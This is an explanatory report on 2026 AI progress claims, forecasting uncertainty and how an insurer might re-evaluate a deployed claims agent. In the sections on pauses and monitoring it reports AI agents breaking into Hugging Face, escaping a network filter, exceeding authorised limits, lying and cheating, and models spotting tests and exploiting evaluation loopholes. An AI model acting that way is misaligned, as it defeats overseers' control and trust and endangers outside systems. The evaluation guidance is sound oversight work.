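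A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. The headline claim may well be right, but the argument in the paper still hasn't been formally checked.

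Judging the model's success rate also requires knowing how many problems it attempted. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant. If the 372 groups of results correspond to 372 of those problems, OpenAI published results for about 9% of them. Sutherland wants the company to release the problems that the model failed to solve as well. Some mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of certain very specific questions, and suspect that the model proposed them itself. Answering a question that nobody had asked before would be less impressive than solving a problem that experts had worked on for decades.

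Checking is slow partly because the papers are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A model that produces an average result with the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's time can easily produce results faster than qualified people can judge them.

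On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results:

- A proof of the local smoothing conjecture, about how waves spread. OpenAI says that it also settles the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in every dimension.
- A disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists use to argue that many problems have no fast solution.
- A proof that certain theories in particle physics, related to another of the million-dollar problems, are mathematically sound.

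OpenAI published the first two results at once, and the second has a formal Lean proof. It is withholding the third, a 1,147-page proof, while a group of physicists led by the Nobel laureate David Gross examines it. The reviewers of the second result include two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, they stressed in an open letter that taking part doesn't mean certifying the proof.

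The choice of reviewers is disputed. AGMAI, an independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted, advised AI companies against giving selected experts early access. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the panel warned of unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection. Having a famous reviewer on a committee can make a result look confirmed well before the review is finished.

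### Who made the discovery?

A claim about AI's part in a scientific result can be misleading even when the result is sound. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

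The objection is about credit, so it doesn't cast doubt on the enzymes, but it does change what we can infer from the episode about the pace of AI. A model that finds a new system unaided can do work that would take a skilled team years, while one that builds on four years of a team's findings may have contributed only the last step. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to reconstruct who knew what, and when.

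The Navier–Stokes solution led to a similar dispute. Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. Infobae reports that the company denied this. A Lean proof can't settle such a dispute, because Lean checks the proof's logic and doesn't record where the ideas came from.

### No general confirmation rate

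We can't use these cases to estimate how likely the next announcement is to hold up. They attracted scrutiny because they were prominent or disputed, and announcements that nobody checks don't make the news again. Calculating a confirmation rate would require a list of announcements drawn up in advance, a fixed date for checking each one, and a rule for claims that are only partly true.

The result would depend mostly on that rule. Astra holds the ARC-AGI-3 record with either harness, so a generous judge would count the claim as confirmed, while a stricter one would call the 99.9% misleading and the claim of AGI unsupported. The three withdrawn manuscripts are among the few claims here that clearly failed.

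A deadline for checking claims would matter almost as much. Mathematicians normally take months or years to accept a major proof, while the leading model on the ECI changes about every seven weeks, so many claims about a model will still be unresolved when its successor arrives. A rate measured after two months would mostly reflect which claims are quick to check.

### From announcement to access

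Customers could use most leading models of 2026 almost as soon as they were announced. In Epoch's data, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 each have the same publication and release date. OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, 117 days later.

GPT-6 Astra took a little longer than most models to reach customers. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported on the unreleased model's possible cyberattack abilities. On 3 September, OpenAI gave the model to selected organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it over the coming days. OpenAI advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios.

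The model behind the mathematics results has gone the longest without a public release. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September, and the model was still unreleased when Infobae wrote about it on 29 November, 82 days later. Outsiders can check its proofs but can't test how often it fails or whether it would solve problems they choose.

An AI model can have wide effects even when few people have access to it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its partners were using the model to find and fix software flaws ahead of the public release. In June, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch takes this as a sign that AI is finding flaws on a large scale, although the timing alone can't show how many of them Mythos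 found. Each disclosure gave other organisations a flaw to repair, whether or not they could use the model.

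## How far ahead can these trends be trusted?

A single forecast of AI progress is reasonable for about a year. Plans for two or more years ahead need several scenarios, including one in which progress slows and one in which it speeds up. The records of AI progress are short, fast-improving technologies tend to have erratic trends, and past forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Companies can also deliberately interrupt a trend, as OpenAI did when it paused training in 2026.

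### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well simple extrapolation predicts the cost of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, and K is the typical size of the random shocks. A shock lasts, because the next year's change starts from the new level. Forecasters who fit a straight line assume that costs return to the line after a bad year, so they tend to underestimate their errors.

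Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from m years of data and extends it T years ahead. The average squared error is then approximately

K² × (T + T²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which no amount of past data can remove. The second comes from the error in μ, which pushes the forecast further off course every year. For a forecast three years ahead, the part in brackets is

- with three years of data: 3 + 9/3 = 6
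- with twenty years of data: 3 + 9/20 = 3.45

The typical error is the square root, so it is only about a third larger with three years of data. For a forecast ten years ahead, it is 70% larger.

A worse problem with a short series is that the forecaster also has to estimate K. The full formula accounts for this by multiplying the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is about 1.1 for twenty years of data and 3 for four years. With three years, the denominator is zero, so the formula can't be used to estimate the size of the error.

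Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from each past date, using only the five yearly changes in cost before it. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as in the simple version of the formula, because good years tended to follow good years. At the longest range, progress was usually a little slower than forecast. The results probably make extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is, because the researchers had dropped 13 other technologies that showed no clear improvement.

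### Why AI is harder to forecast than transistors

Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the rate of improvement explains 87% of the variation in K. The cost of a transistor fell about 39% a year, with a K of 0.24, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell 57% a year, with a K of 0.83. The table uses the simple formula to show the factor by which a three-year forecast for each would typically miss.

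| Technology | With twenty years of data | With three years of data |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
| DNA sequencing | 4.7 times | 7.6 times |

The size of the shocks matters much more here than the length of the record. The lowest price of a given AI ability has fallen at least fivefold a year, faster than the cost of DNA sequencing. If AI follows the same pattern, its forecast errors could be larger than any in the table. That is uncertain because such a rate lies outside the range of the data. The best ECI score has also risen quite smoothly since September 2024, but we can't tell from two years of smooth progress how large the shocks will be.

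Farmer and Lafond had 38 years of data on transistor costs. They studied only costs, which have a natural unit, whereas changing the test questions can alter an AI trend even if the models stay the same. Moore started with just five data points and had to halve his predicted rate after ten years.

Basing a forecast on something other than time may not make it much more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up that Lafond co-wrote, also tested Wright's law, under which costs fall as total production rises. In the great majority of cases, forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. AI forecasts based on compute and those based on dates could well miss in similar ways too, since a surprise in AI research would throw off both.

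### How past AI forecasts have done

Forecasts based on judgement instead of a formula have had mixed results so far. The most detailed test is AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 that describes month by month how AI might develop. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing.

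AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027* scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Overall, the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, an event the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around mid-2029.

The average combines different kinds of error. AI Futures Project had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025, because METR had not yet published its trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had assumed for the beginning of the year. Much of that shortfall therefore came from a wrong starting point and is weak evidence about the rate of progress. But AI companies' revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted, as one of the graders noted in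 a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

Other forecasts for 2025 also ran too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters who overshot shouldn't, as a group, change their views much because of it. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions*, an online collection of graded forecasts, rates as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, though OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that a later model had solved one. If that holds up, the forecast was less than a year too early.

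Some forecasts have underestimated AI progress. ARC Prize expected its ARC-AGI-3 games to challenge AI for longer than they did. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert it surveys is substantially underestimating progress.

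Long-range forecasts differ so much that many of them must be badly wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. A month later, the forecasting site Metaculus listed October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for the first "weakly general" one. The gap is partly due to different definitions, since the institute's AGI must outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

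People who agree about benchmark progress can still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI contrasts the forecasts of Lifland and the company Mechanize, which differ largely over how well benchmark progress indicates progress towards human-level AI. A forecaster can therefore predict next year's scores correctly but misjudge their consequences.

Forecasters also change their minds quickly. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from their group moved the dates slightly earlier still. Revising a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but such quick reversals suggest that long-range dates depend heavily on evidence from the latest few months.

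### Why progress might slow

The growth in training compute comes mostly from spending, which can't keep rising at its current rate for long. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost grows 3.5-fold a year, a run five years later would cost $525 billion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites forthcoming work by the economist Basil Halperin, who argues that AI investment could "run out of GDP" if the wider economy grows too slowly to pay for it.

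Money also can't immediately buy more electricity or memory chips, because power stations and chip factories take years to build. Local opposition adds to the delay. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a report in The Economist that such opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

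Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written essays on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reason is that developers have used up some of the cheapest ways to add compute. When post-training cost 1% as much as pre-training, they could increase it tenfold and raise the total cost by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase in post-training makes the total 5.5 times as high.

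Data could become a limit too, but developers can keep buying or creating new material for post-training, perhaps with AI's help, so it is hard to say when a shortage would begin to slow progress.

Slower growth in compute would probably slow software progress as well, since some methods work best in large training runs. Existing abilities would still get cheaper, though. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that even if investment stopped growing, better chips and methods would cut the cost of running a fixed workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This assumes that chips and methods would keep improving without growing investment, which may be too optimistic.

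### Can AI research speed itself up?

AI could also accelerate its own development, if better models make researchers more productive and the researchers then build better models. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors calculate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* how strong this feedback must be to sustain itself. By this they mean that progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added researchers or compute. The condition is

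return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of software progress > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which makes the return 1. They also estimate that the ECI rises 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The feedback then sustains itself if one ECI point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort, because that much extra research produces roughly another point.

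Their rough estimate is that each ECI point actually raises productivity by 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and the ECI score of the company's models had risen 16 points since it introduced its coding agent in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. At that rate, each point leads to only about 0.6 of another (6.5 × 0.09), which leads to about 0.35 more, and so on until the effect fades out.

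Feedback that can't sustain itself can still matter a lot. Adding up that series gives

1 + 0.6 + 0.35 + … ≈ 2.4

so progress could eventually be about 2.4 times as fast as without the feedback. The estimate is therefore compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before.

Neither the 9% nor the 15% is reliable. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold estimate is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found reported gains of 1.4- to twofold, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. But the threshold may be too high as well. If software progress is tenfold a year, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses, and research effort still triples, the return to research is

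log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1

and the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then be high enough. The conclusion that feedback isn't yet self-sustaining is a reasonable reading of weak data, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse it.

The feedback appears to be getting stronger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a test of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

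Even strong feedback might produce only a short spurt. Suppose a training run has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step free would halve the total cost, but AI couldn't reduce it further. AI might also become excellent at improving code, where a computer can check the result, without getting much better at choosing research questions or at most other work. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

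### Pauses in 2026

A forecast based on past data also can't account for a company's decision to pause training. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

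A longer interruption followed in September, when an agent in training got past OpenAI's network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that involved tools. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters soon reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

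A two-week pause hardly affects the trend, since 14 ECI points a year is only about half a point every two weeks. Even a long pause by one company might delay the frontier by only a few months, because its rivals are close behind. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten best models, from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of each other on the study's scale, or roughly four months of progress.

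An industry-wide pause would break the trend. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September that companies need to pace frontier development, according to the news agency ANI, but they haven't agreed on a common limit. Planners should treat a coordinated pause as a possible scenario, because they can't estimate its likelihood from past growth rates.

### How soon would a change be noticeable?

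Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method could detect an acceleration. They created artificial benchmark results in which models suddenly began to improve two, four or eight times as fast. They then fitted two connected straight lines to the best models' estimated capabilities and counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steep enough. With moderate noise in the scores, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months.

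Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half to four times the usual level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up, as might happen if a single company made a breakthrough.

The drawback is the rate of false alarms, which averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pace has really doubled, and the method always notices when it has. The probability that an alarm is correct is then

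0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) ≈ 23%

More than three out of four alarms would be false. An alarm is a good reason to look at other evidence, such as METR's time horizons or developers' internal results, but it isn't enough on its own to justify changing a long-term plan.

The method could also miss real changes. It measured the 2024 acceleration at 1.95-fold, just below the twofold threshold for an alarm. A forecaster who had extended the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

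A speed-up would be hard to detect early with current data. If the pace of the ECI doubled, the best model would be only about three points ahead of the old trend after two and a half months. Epoch's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is almost 12 points wide, and a new model takes the lead only about every seven weeks, so the evidence would be one or two uncertain scores. Outsiders would have to wait even longer if the models that beat the old trend were still unreleased.

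Ho and colleagues didn't test how soon a slowdown would show. A long period without a new leader on the ECI would be one rough sign. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the longest anyone led was 98 days, so a lead of four or five months would be unusual.

### One forecast or several

Extending the trend has worked fairly well over one year. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, Ho and colleagues' formulas give a time horizon of about 27 hours for the best model 13 months later. GPT-6 Astra came out that month, with a reported time horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.5, which is small compared with METR's usual margins of error.

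The same method is much less precise over three years. For October 2028, Ho and colleagues projected a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that range is almost 12 times the bottom, even though the projection assumes the pace won't change. *From AGI to ASI* warns that uncertainty about exponential growth can widen so quickly that a median forecast may not be much use for decisions.

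The table shows how the best ECI score would change if progress slowed down or sped up. The slow scenario uses the historical rate for models that don't reason, and the fast one doubles the current rate. For comparison, GPT-5 scored about 25 points more than GPT-4.

| Scenario | Gain after one year | Gain after two years | Gain after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: 6 points a year | 6 | 12 | 18 |
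| Current: 14 points a year | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| Fast: 28 points a year | 28 | 56 | 84 |

If the pace changes halfway through the first year, a forecast based on the current rate will be wrong by only four to seven points. That is similar to the uncertainty in a single model's score, so one forecast with a margin of error is enough for most plans. After two years, the slow and fast scenarios can be 44 points apart, far more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A safety plan that suits one scenario may be useless in the other, so anyone planning that far ahead should prepare for both.

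## How should an organisation track the state of the art when judging a system in use?

An organisation should test its AI system on its own work, compare it with alternatives it could actually use, and schedule the next review according to how fast AI is progressing. It should also retest after events such as a new version from the provider, because these can make an assessment out of date immediately. The newest model is usually worth testing, but it isn't always safer or better value than the one already in use.

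Suppose a travel insurer uses an AI agent for the 5,000 claims under $1,000 it receives each month. The agent reads the documents, emails customers for anything missing and drafts a decision. An employee approves every payment. In January the insurer tested the agent on past claims, found that 80% of its drafts were right, and judged it safe and good enough.

### How an assessment goes out of date

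The January result can stop being true even if the model's parameters don't change, partly because better prompts and tools can get more out of the same model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much such techniques improved performance at the time. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the extra training compute needed to match it.

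| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 times, on many tests | 10 times |
| Running the model as an agent that divides up the task and learns from its mistakes | over 10 times, on a coding test | about 80 times |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | over 26 times, on a mathematics test | 200 times |
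| Training the model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 times, on facts, mathematics and dates | unchanged |

Only the last of these alters the model's parameters, and it took about 0.1% of the original training compute. Most of the gains are minimum estimates. The tool-using model, for example, beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, so its gain was at least that large. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers and had little confidence in any single figure. The gains also apply to particular tasks, and asking for step-by-step reasoning probably helps today's reasoning models less, because they already reason that way.

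The software around a model still matters in 2026, though. OpenAI almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. These techniques can also create new risks. If the insurer's IT department gives the agent access to the payment system, the January test no longer covers everything the agent can do.

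Providers also change versions, and customers may find it hard to keep up. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, within the same month. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected the views of more than 250 people at workshops run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One participant said it was difficult to check new features in existing AI products before they go live.

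People outside the organisation get better systems too. Open-weight models have recently matched the best closed ones within about four to seven months, so a fraudster who wants to fake a hotel receipt soon has better tools. The insurer's agent could stay just as accurate on honest claims but let more fraud through.

Better alternatives can also make an assessment out of date, even if the system works as it did before. If a system was judged good enough in January because no affordable model did better, that reason may no longer hold by June.

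### How long does a safety margin last?

Some of these changes are gradual enough to plan for. Suppose an assessment holds as long as some ability stays below a limit, and the limit is m times the current level. If the ability doubles every T months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t months. It reaches the limit when this factor equals m, so the margin lasts

t = T × log₂(m)

| Doubling time | 1.5-fold margin | Twofold margin | Fourfold margin | Tenfold margin |
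|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 14 months | 24 months | 48 months | 80 months |
| 7 months | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months | 13 months |

The first row shows the pace of Moore's law, the second METR's long-run trend for time horizons, and the third the pace of recent years. With a fourfold margin, an organisation that planned by Moore's law would wait four years when it should wait at most eight months.

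The insurer could apply this to forged documents. Suppose its fraud team estimates that a skilled forger needs four hours to produce a convincing set of receipts, bookings and medical letters, and that freely available models have a 50% time horizon of one hour on such work. The margin is then fourfold and lasts eight months if the time horizon doubles every four months.

The insurer also needs time to respond. If a review takes one month and new document checks take another two, it should start the review after five months, in June.

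However, doubling the time horizon doesn't necessarily double the risk. On METR's curve, success falls gradually as tasks get longer. If it falls as slowly as it did for Claude Opus 4.5, a model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds at about 26% of four-hour tasks. The rate rises to 37% with a two-hour horizon and 50% with a four-hour horizon, so quadrupling the horizon only roughly doubles the success rate. A fraudster who can easily try again might be satisfied with 26%, in which case the insurer never had a fourfold margin. But if the insurer also confirms every booking with the airline, even perfect forgeries might do little damage.

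The doubling time is also uncertain, because METR doesn't test forgery and the insurer is applying a trend measured on programming and similar work. A sudden advance, like the one in cyberattack skills in April 2026, could also remove much of the margin at once. The formula therefore gives the longest reasonable wait, but doesn't guarantee safety until then.

Sometimes the margin depends on price. If an attack is possible today but costs four times what it would earn the attacker, and that cost falls fivefold a year, the margin lasts just over ten months.

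Davidson and colleagues also suggest a "safety buffer", meaning that developers would introduce protective measures before a model reaches a level known to be dangerous, because later techniques could raise its abilities. If a model was trained with a twentieth of the compute needed to reach the dangerous level, one new technique with a compute-equivalent gain of five would cut that margin from twentyfold to fourfold.

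### The decision and the register

The insurer has to decide whether the agent should go on drafting decisions on claims under $1,000 until the next review. Asking whether the agent is state of the art is a poor way to decide, because the best performance anywhere may have little to do with travel claims. The insurer should write down in advance which results would lead it to keep the agent, restrict it, replace it or switch it off. Otherwise, employees who like the system can too easily explain away a bad result.

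NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the agency's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, recommends that organisations determine whether a system achieves its intended purpose and make someone responsible for replacing or deactivating one that doesn't. It also recommends that they keep an inventory of their AI systems and document the test sets, measures and tools they use to evaluate them.

For the insurer, the inventory could be a dated register with an entry like this one:

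| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the agent may keep drafting decisions on claims under $1,000 |
| Model | Provider, exact version, reasoning setting and date of the last change |
| Harness | Prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts |
| Permissions | May read claim files and email customers; may not contact anyone else or make payments |
| Last test | January: 160 of 200 drafts right, no unauthorised actions |
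| Next review | June, or earlier if a trigger occurs |

The exact version matters because a provider may use the same product name for a series of different models. If the provider offers fixed, dated versions, the insurer should ask for one. It should record the harness in as much detail as the model, or it won't know what caused a change in the results.

### Testing on real work

The insurer's test set consists of 200 past claims, and experienced employees have agreed on the right decision for each. The insurer should keep these claims private so that developers can't train on them, and remove personal details before sending them to a provider. A random sample would contain few of the cases that matter most for safety, so it's worth adding a separate set of known forgeries and unusual claims.

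Agreeing on the right answers may be the hardest part. Rao and colleagues report that reliable answers for checking a system in use are often late, expensive or unavailable. The insurer may learn that a claim was fraudulent only months later, and will never discover some of the fraud it missed. Its test can therefore measure how often the agent agrees with experienced employees, but not how often both miss fraud.

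The test should also look like ordinary work. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The insurer can reduce this problem by giving the agent test claims in the same format as live ones, with the same tools and instructions. NIST also recommends measuring performance under conditions similar to actual use. It says regular assessments should involve independent assessors, or at least internal experts who didn't help develop the system.

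In June the insurer runs the same 200 claims through its current version, the provider's new version, a leading frontier model and an affordable open-weight model. It adapts the prompts to each model, because a model may do worse with prompts written for another.

| Model | Drafts right | Running cost per claim | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 160 (80%) | $0.10 | 0 |
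| Provider's new version | 172 (86%) | $0.14 | 3 |
| Leading frontier model | 176 (88%) | $0.90 | 1 |
| Open-weight model | 158 (79%) | $0.03 | 0 |

The insurer should also compare these results with those of employees working without the agent, since NIST recommends considering alternatives that don't use AI. For some types of claim, a simple form or a fixed rule might do better than any of the models.

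### Which differences are real?

Some of the differences in the table could be chance. If a system is right on a proportion p of n tasks, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the random error, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 2.8 points

The difference between two systems' scores includes the random error of both. If each score has a standard error of 2.8 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 2.8, or about 4 points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so two systems with success rates near 80% have to differ by about 8 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

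Adding claims to the test shrinks this margin only slowly. The insurer would need 800 claims to cut it from 8 points to 4, and about 3,100 to cut it to 2. If the true difference were 8 points, a test with 200 claims would give a significant result only about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 11 points for that test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

By this standard, the new version's 6-point lead over the current one could be luck. But both versions handled the same 200 claims, so the insurer can compare them claim by claim. Suppose the new version was right on 18 claims that the current one got wrong, and wrong on 6 that the current one got right. The other 176 claims don't help to tell them apart. The standard error of the difference is then

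√(18 + 6 − (18 − 6)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 2.4 points

This gives a margin of error of 4.7 points, so the new version is probably better, by between 1 and 11 points. The 8-point rule is therefore useful for comparing scores from separate tests but too strict when an organisation has the results for each task.

The open-weight model scored only 1 point below the current version, but with a margin of error of 8 points, it could be as much as 9 points worse.

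Rare failures are even harder to measure. If a system takes no unauthorised actions in 200 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/200, or 1.5%. At 5,000 claims a month, that would be 75 unauthorised actions. The current version's clean record is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, and the new version's three unauthorised actions don't prove that it is worse. The insurer should still find out what happened in each of the three cases, because the harm from one serious failure can outweigh a gain of a few points in accuracy.

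Many organisations may skip this kind of calculation. A participant in the NIST workshops called recording uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Agents can also give different results when they repeat the same task, so the insurer should run each claim several times and average the results. This reduces the uncertainty from variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from sampling only 200 claims.

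### Which evidence should count most?

For everyday accuracy, the insurer should trust its own tests most, then independent tests, and then the developer's published results. Its own tests use the same documents, tools and instructions as the real job. Independent tests use someone else's tasks, but the testers have less reason than the developer to favour the product. Developers choose which results to advertise and how to run the tests, and the harness alone can greatly change a score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

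The order can change for questions about rare or dangerous behaviour. The insurer has neither the staff nor the secure computers to test whether an agent would attack other companies' systems, so a specialist such as AISI has better evidence. The insurer should also take a developer's warning about its own model seriously, because developers can see more of a model's internal workings and earlier versions than anyone else and have little reason to invent faults in their own products.

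Evidence from use can fill some of the gaps. Employees correct about 20% of the agent's drafts. With 5,000 claims a month, the standard error of that rate is about 0.6 percentage points, so a rise to 22% would almost certainly be real. However, the rate also depends on how carefully employees check. If they begin to approve drafts without reading them, the correction rate will fall and the system will seem to improve.

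### When to test again

A scheduled review is too slow for sudden changes, so the insurer also needs re-evaluation triggers.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The scheduled date arrives | Run the full comparison |
| The provider changes or withdraws the version | Test the replacement before using it |
| The agent gets a new tool, prompt or permission | Repeat the test, including attempts to make the agent exceed its permissions |
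| Employees correct more than 22% of drafts in a month | Look for changes in the claims, the system or the employees' own standards |
| The agent takes an unauthorised action or misses a major fraud | Suspend the function involved and investigate |
| A freely available model becomes much better at forgery | Test the document checks immediately |
| A new model takes the lead on public benchmarks | Try a small sample of claims and continue only if the results are promising |

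A new model takes the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index about every seven weeks, so an organisation that ran a full comparison each time would run seven or eight a year. Most of these new models are only slightly better than the previous leader, and a test with 200 claims couldn't detect the difference.

Official guidance leaves most of these choices to the organisation. NIST's framework recommends deciding how often to review risks but doesn't suggest a frequency. Participants in its workshops asked how often to re-evaluate systems. Rao and colleagues list the criteria for triggering a re-evaluation among the open questions. They also found a lack of tools for comparing models, and a need for agreed baselines and review thresholds. These findings come from invited practitioners and a review of 87 papers, so they don't show how many organisations have solved these problems themselves.

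NIST is now revising the framework. According to a notice on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the White House asked the agency in a plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. None of these changes would specify when an organisation should test again.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for AI in medical devices. Normally a manufacturer needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how the manufacturer can get planned changes approved in advance.

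The plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how it will reduce the risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, whether people install them or the software updates itself. The changes must stay within the device's intended use, according to Healthcare Dive. The guidance is only a recommendation, but Congress gave such plans a legal basis in December 2022.

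The insurer could use this idea for minor updates. Its plan might allow the IT department to install a new version of the same model if it passes the 200-claim test and takes no unauthorised actions. A new permission or a different type of claim would fall outside the plan and need a full review. The plan would save time on routine changes and stop people from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results.

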